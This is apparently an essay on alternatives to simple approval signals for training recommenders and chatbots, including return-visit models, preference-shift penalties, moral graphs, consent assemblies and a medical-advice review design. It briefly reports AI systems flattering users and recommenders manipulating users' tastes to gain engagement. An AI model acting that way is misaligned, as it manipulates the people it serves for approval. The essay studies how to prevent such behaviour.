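Waiting longer to measure a signal can be as useful as asking a better question. Facebook once gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer checks on quality, such as those against clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. A typical launch test lasts one or two weeks, so it would have made the ranking with fewer checks look better.

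Users can also give instructions through controls such as "see less like this". Using one of these controls is better evidence of what someone wants in future than a like, because it is a request for change. But on most platforms, at most a few per cent of users use any control other than the follow button. The default setting also matters. An internal Meta document from 2021 reported that 0.72% of people hid their like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% left them hidden when the setting was already on. Neither figure measures how many people want their like counts hidden.

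Rare complaints can still be valuable. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When its ranking included signals such as clicks on the X in a post's corner, scores on the "worth your time" question rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. Some users abuse these controls by reporting posts they want to hide from others, so platforms limit how much any one person's reports count.

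A newer proposal, *CTRL-Rec* (2025), would let people control a recommender in ordinary language. Experts at the workshop had doubted that users who ignore a button would write a sentence. This is less of a problem for chatbots, whose users already write sentences. The café owner could tell her chatbot to "be blunt about money", which is a commitment in advance, like a limit on screen time. She might still press thumbs-down the first time it was blunt. If she had thought about the instruction before writing it, the developer would have a good reason to give it more weight than the rating.

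### Learning from when people return

Surveys interrupt people, whereas a platform can record their return visits without asking anything. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose inferring lasting value from the timing of these visits rather than from how long people stay. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, only the deliberate self decided whether to visit. Agarwal and colleagues, who were at Meta, accept that impulse brings people back too, but assume that its pull fades sooner. They model a user's rate of visits at time t as

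rate = μ + Σ [a₁b₁e^(−b₁(t − t′)) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂(t − t′))],

where μ is her usual rate and the sum covers her past visits, each at a time t′. The numbers a₁ and a₂ are how many further visits a past visit triggers, on average, through impulse and through lasting value. The numbers b₁ and b₂ are how quickly the two effects fade, with b₁ larger than b₂.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that b₁ is 2 per day and b₂ is 0.1 per day. A session of kitchen-disaster clips and a session of short lessons might then compare like this:

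| Session | Visits from impulse (a₁) | Visits from lasting value (a₂) | Extra visits per day, one day later | Extra visits per day, one week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster clips | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.002 |
| Lessons | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.020 |

The clips trigger slightly more visits overall (0.55 against 0.5), so a platform that counted only return visits would favor them. But after a week, the lessons bring her back about eight times as often as the clips do.

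Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a platform could separate the two effects if its users behaved as the formula describes. In their experiments on synthetic data, ranking by the inferred value served users much better than ranking by engagement. They haven't shown that real users behave this way.

The main objection is that lasting habits also bring people back. Agarwal and colleagues say that they don't model long-term addictive behaviour. If someone opens an app every evening because she always has, the formula would probably count this as lasting value. Allcott and colleagues' results suggest that social media use is partly a habit of this kind. The formula could also undervalue a chatbot's help, because a man whose tax question got a complete answer may not need to return until next year.

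The timing of visits helps show whether someone is acting on more than a passing impulse, but not whether the system created the desire to return. A developer could ask a random sample of returning users whether they are glad they came back, though users who have grown attached to a chatbot might say yes because of that attachment.

### Penalising changes in taste

A developer worried about influence could instead penalise the system for changing people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, train a model on users' past behaviour to predict how an unreleased recommender would change their tastes. They then compare the predicted changes with changes they judge safe.

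They use two baselines for safety. One is the taste a user had at the start. The other is the taste she would have developed with random recommendations, which they use as a rough substitute for having no recommender. The system is then trained to maximise

engagement by current taste + ν₁ × engagement by initial taste + ν₂ × engagement by taste after random recommendations,

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the importance of the two baselines. A recommendation scores well only if it would appeal to the person she is now and to the people she was or might have been.

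The researchers tested this on simulated users whose tastes they could measure exactly. The table shows the total scores by each standard.

| Recommender | Current taste | Initial taste | Taste after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Looks far ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks far ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

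Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender achieved the most engagement by moving users towards tastes that made them more predictable. Its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial tastes. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30% that the researchers call slight but a company might consider large.

The higher scores in the last two columns are not surprising, since the training rewarded them directly. The method also worked when training relied on the predictive model instead of the simulated users, which is more encouraging. In that case, the three scores added up to 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. But the predictive model estimated the unpenalised total at 7.17, so it would have made the harmful recommender look much better than it was. The experiment also doesn't show how common the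 problem is, because the researchers designed the simulated users so that a recommender would benefit from changing their tastes.

Choosing a baseline is harder than applying the penalty. If the café owner learns why lenders ask about rent and begins to prefer answers with figures, a comparison with her initial preferences would count that change as a loss. Random recommendations are a somewhat reasonable baseline for a feed, but it makes no sense to compare a chatbot with one that answers at random. A developer could instead compare users with a randomly chosen group who had a plainer version, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmer and colder chatbots. But the plainer version influences people too, and a difference between the groups wouldn't show that the change was bad, because a good tutor's pupils would also differ from pupils without one.

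Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that any list of safe changes will be incomplete, so their method will penalise some harmless changes. They suggest treating a large departure from the baseline as a reason to investigate, which seems better for a chatbot than penalising it automatically.

### Asking which value is wiser

Someone may like a flattering answer and still think that a chatbot ought to be candid. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes *moral graph elicitation*, a way to collect judgements about how a chatbot ought to behave. The method records users' values on "values cards", then links two cards when people consider one wiser than the other in a particular context. These links form a "moral graph".

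For example, the context might be a nervous person sharing a risky business plan. One card could describe finding whatever gives her confidence, and another finding what she needs to know to decide for herself. If people consider the second card wiser, the graph links the first to the second. This gives the developer a reason to prefer candour, which a thumbs-up could not provide.

Asking people to evaluate their values, instead of reacting to an answer, addresses endorsement more directly than the earlier remedies do. These general judgements may also be fairly stable, as they seemed to be among PRISM's participants after two years.

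However, people can agree on a value and disagree about what it requires. One person may think that helping the café owner decide for herself means bringing up the rent without being asked, and another may think it means answering only what she asked. A model has to settle on an interpretation, and in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, a model wrote a rubric for social harmony that discouraged corrections.

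Combining people's judgements can also fail to identify a wisest value. Suppose three equal groups rank three values from wisest to least wise as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds then consider A wiser than B, two thirds consider B wiser than C, and two thirds consider C wiser than A, so no value is judged wiser than both others by a majority. People may also form their views about wisdom on the spot, so repeating and rewording questions is as useful here as it is for ordinary ratings.

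### Letting an assembly consent

Even a perfect measure of what people want would not give a developer permission to use their conversations. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes *consent assemblies*, in which a representative group decides for everyone whether companies may use data for a particular purpose. The paper models them on citizens' assemblies, whose organisers typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people and select 30 to 200 of them by lottery so that the group resembles the population. Members of a consent assembly would hear from companies and independent experts, discuss the proposed use, and then accept it, reject it or set conditions.

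In one of their imagined cases, a start-up offers to buy photographs that people uploaded to other websites years ago, so it can train an image generator. It would be hard to ask everyone involved, because some have deleted their accounts and others only appear in a friend's picture. The assembly that considers the offer therefore includes people who never used the websites. A separate assembly includes women and racialised people, two groups that AI systems have often harmed. The main assembly refuses the offer because the original users couldn't have foreseen this use when they agreed to the terms.

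Kyi and colleagues wrote that ending themselves, so it illustrates the procedure and doesn't show how real people would decide. Citizens' assemblies tend to reach broad agreement. In one study that Kyi and colleagues cite, three quarters of proposed policies had more than 90% support. Kyi and colleagues suggest acting only on recommendations that at least 75% of members support. If 60% of an assembly wanted to let a company train on conversations, the assembly would make no recommendation, and the result would depend on the existing default.

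An assembly's decision would be much better informed than a click on "I agree", but it would not be an authorisation by people who didn't take part. Kyi and colleagues accept that individuals would lose some autonomy and want them to be able to opt out. They also recognise that a group decision may not be specific enough for the GDPR, and suggest that assemblies could instead set defaults for individuals to accept or change. Their proposal would let a company reject a recommendation if it explained why. Under Coyne's account, the assembly would therefore be more like an adviser than an authority, since the company hasn't agreed to be bound.

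Assemblies would also take time, and companies might try to influence them. Because assemblies would decide about the use of data, members could approve training on conversations without considering whether the chatbot should flatter people.

### Norms for a role

An accountant reviewing a client's café plan should mention the rent whether or not the client enjoys hearing about it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that an AI system should likewise follow the standards appropriate to its role instead of trying to satisfy an individual's preferences. For a general-purpose assistant, it argues that the standard should be the ideal of a good assistant.

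People's preferences then become data about how well the system meets the standard. If raters choose the less harmful of two answers, they help the developer find out what "harmless" means in practice, but they don't reveal a reward function in their heads. On this view, the café owner's thumbs-up is useful if it shows that she understood the answer, but it provides almost no evidence that the answer was complete.

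Someone must still choose the standards. Accountants have a profession, laws and long experience to draw on, but the role of a general assistant is new, and companies largely define it themselves. The role can also be unclear within a single conversation, because the café owner may want an accountant in the morning and a friend at night. She could choose the role herself, but then the standards would again depend on her preferences, this time about roles rather than answers.

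The argument gives a good reason not to treat approval as the final test of an answer, but it doesn't establish who has the right to set that test. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o, it relied on a standard it had written itself. Many users probably agreed with that standard, but the company's control over it didn't come from their agreement.

### A design for medical advice

Coyne mainly recommends dividing feedback into separate dimensions and deciding whose judgement should count for each, and why. Medical advice suits this approach because a patient knows whether she understood an answer, while a doctor can better judge whether it was correct. If a man with a sore throat asks a chatbot whether he needs antibiotics, the developer could combine three kinds of evidence about the reply.

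Right after the answer, the developer asks a random sample of users whether they understood it and whether it addressed their worry. Each question has a "not sure" option. The developer uses these ratings to improve clarity and tone but not to judge medical accuracy.

Two weeks later, it contacts users who agreed to a follow-up. It asks what they did, how they are, and whether they have learned anything they wish the chatbot had told them. The last question helps distinguish bad advice from bad luck, which people tend to confuse when they give ratings in hindsight.

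Doctors also review a random sample of conversations, along with any that led to complaints. They don't see the user's rating or what happened later. They check whether the advice was correct, whether the chatbot asked the necessary questions, and whether it named the symptoms that need urgent care. If each doctor is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five will be right about 94% of the time. Majority voting makes less sense for tone, because it would hide that a third of patients found an answer cold.

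Follow-ups can't replace the doctors. Most sore throats clear up without treatment, so a man who took antibiotics he didn't need will usually report that he is fine. Serious harm may also be too rare to show up. If leaving out the warning signs raised the rate of serious complications from 1 in 1,000 patients to 5 in 1,000, the developer would expect 500 follow-ups for each version to include 0.5 cases with the warnings and 2.5 without them. That difference is too small to detect reliably.

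In training, an answer's ratings would count only if it met the doctors' standard, much as Han and colleagues suggested counting hearts only for helpful answers. A wrong answer would therefore gain nothing from being charming. Doctors couldn't review every answer the model wrote during training, so the developer would train another model to predict their verdicts and keep checking its predictions against new verdicts from doctors.

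The three sources will sometimes disagree, and averaging them would hide the reason. The developer could respond like this:

| Patient's first rating | Doctors' verdict | Follow-up | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Wrong or incomplete | Recovered | Give no reward, correct the advice, and warn the patient if he may still be at risk |
| Poor | Correct | Recovered | Keep the advice and improve the explanation |
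| Good | Correct | Got worse, but nothing was missing | Keep the advice for now, and check whether this happens more often than doctors expect |
| Good | Correct | Wishes the chatbot had mentioned something | Ask the doctors whether their standard should include it |
| Good or poor | Doctors disagree | Any result | Leave the answer out of training until they resolve it, and have the chatbot explain the uncertainty |

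Some disagreements are about values rather than medicine. Suppose doctors estimate that a more cautious chatbot would send 50 more people to a clinic for every extra serious illness it caught. Doctors can't settle whether that is worthwhile from medical knowledge alone, and neither can a developer from the thumbs-down of one healthy man who waited three hours at the clinic. A representative panel that had seen the figures would have a better claim to decide, provided the developer had agreed to do what it chose. Its members should judge what the chatbot ought to do rather than which reply they like.

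The design is expensive because it takes so much of doctors' time. If five doctors each spend five minutes on each of 1,000 conversations a week, the reviews take more than 400 hours. The developer could save time by using one doctor for routine cases and five for difficult ones. The follow-up also misses people who don't reply, including some who are too ill, so someone should telephone a random sample of them. A person may be glad to be asked how they are without wanting the developer to train on their conversation, so the developer should ask for separate permission to follow up and to use the conversation for training.
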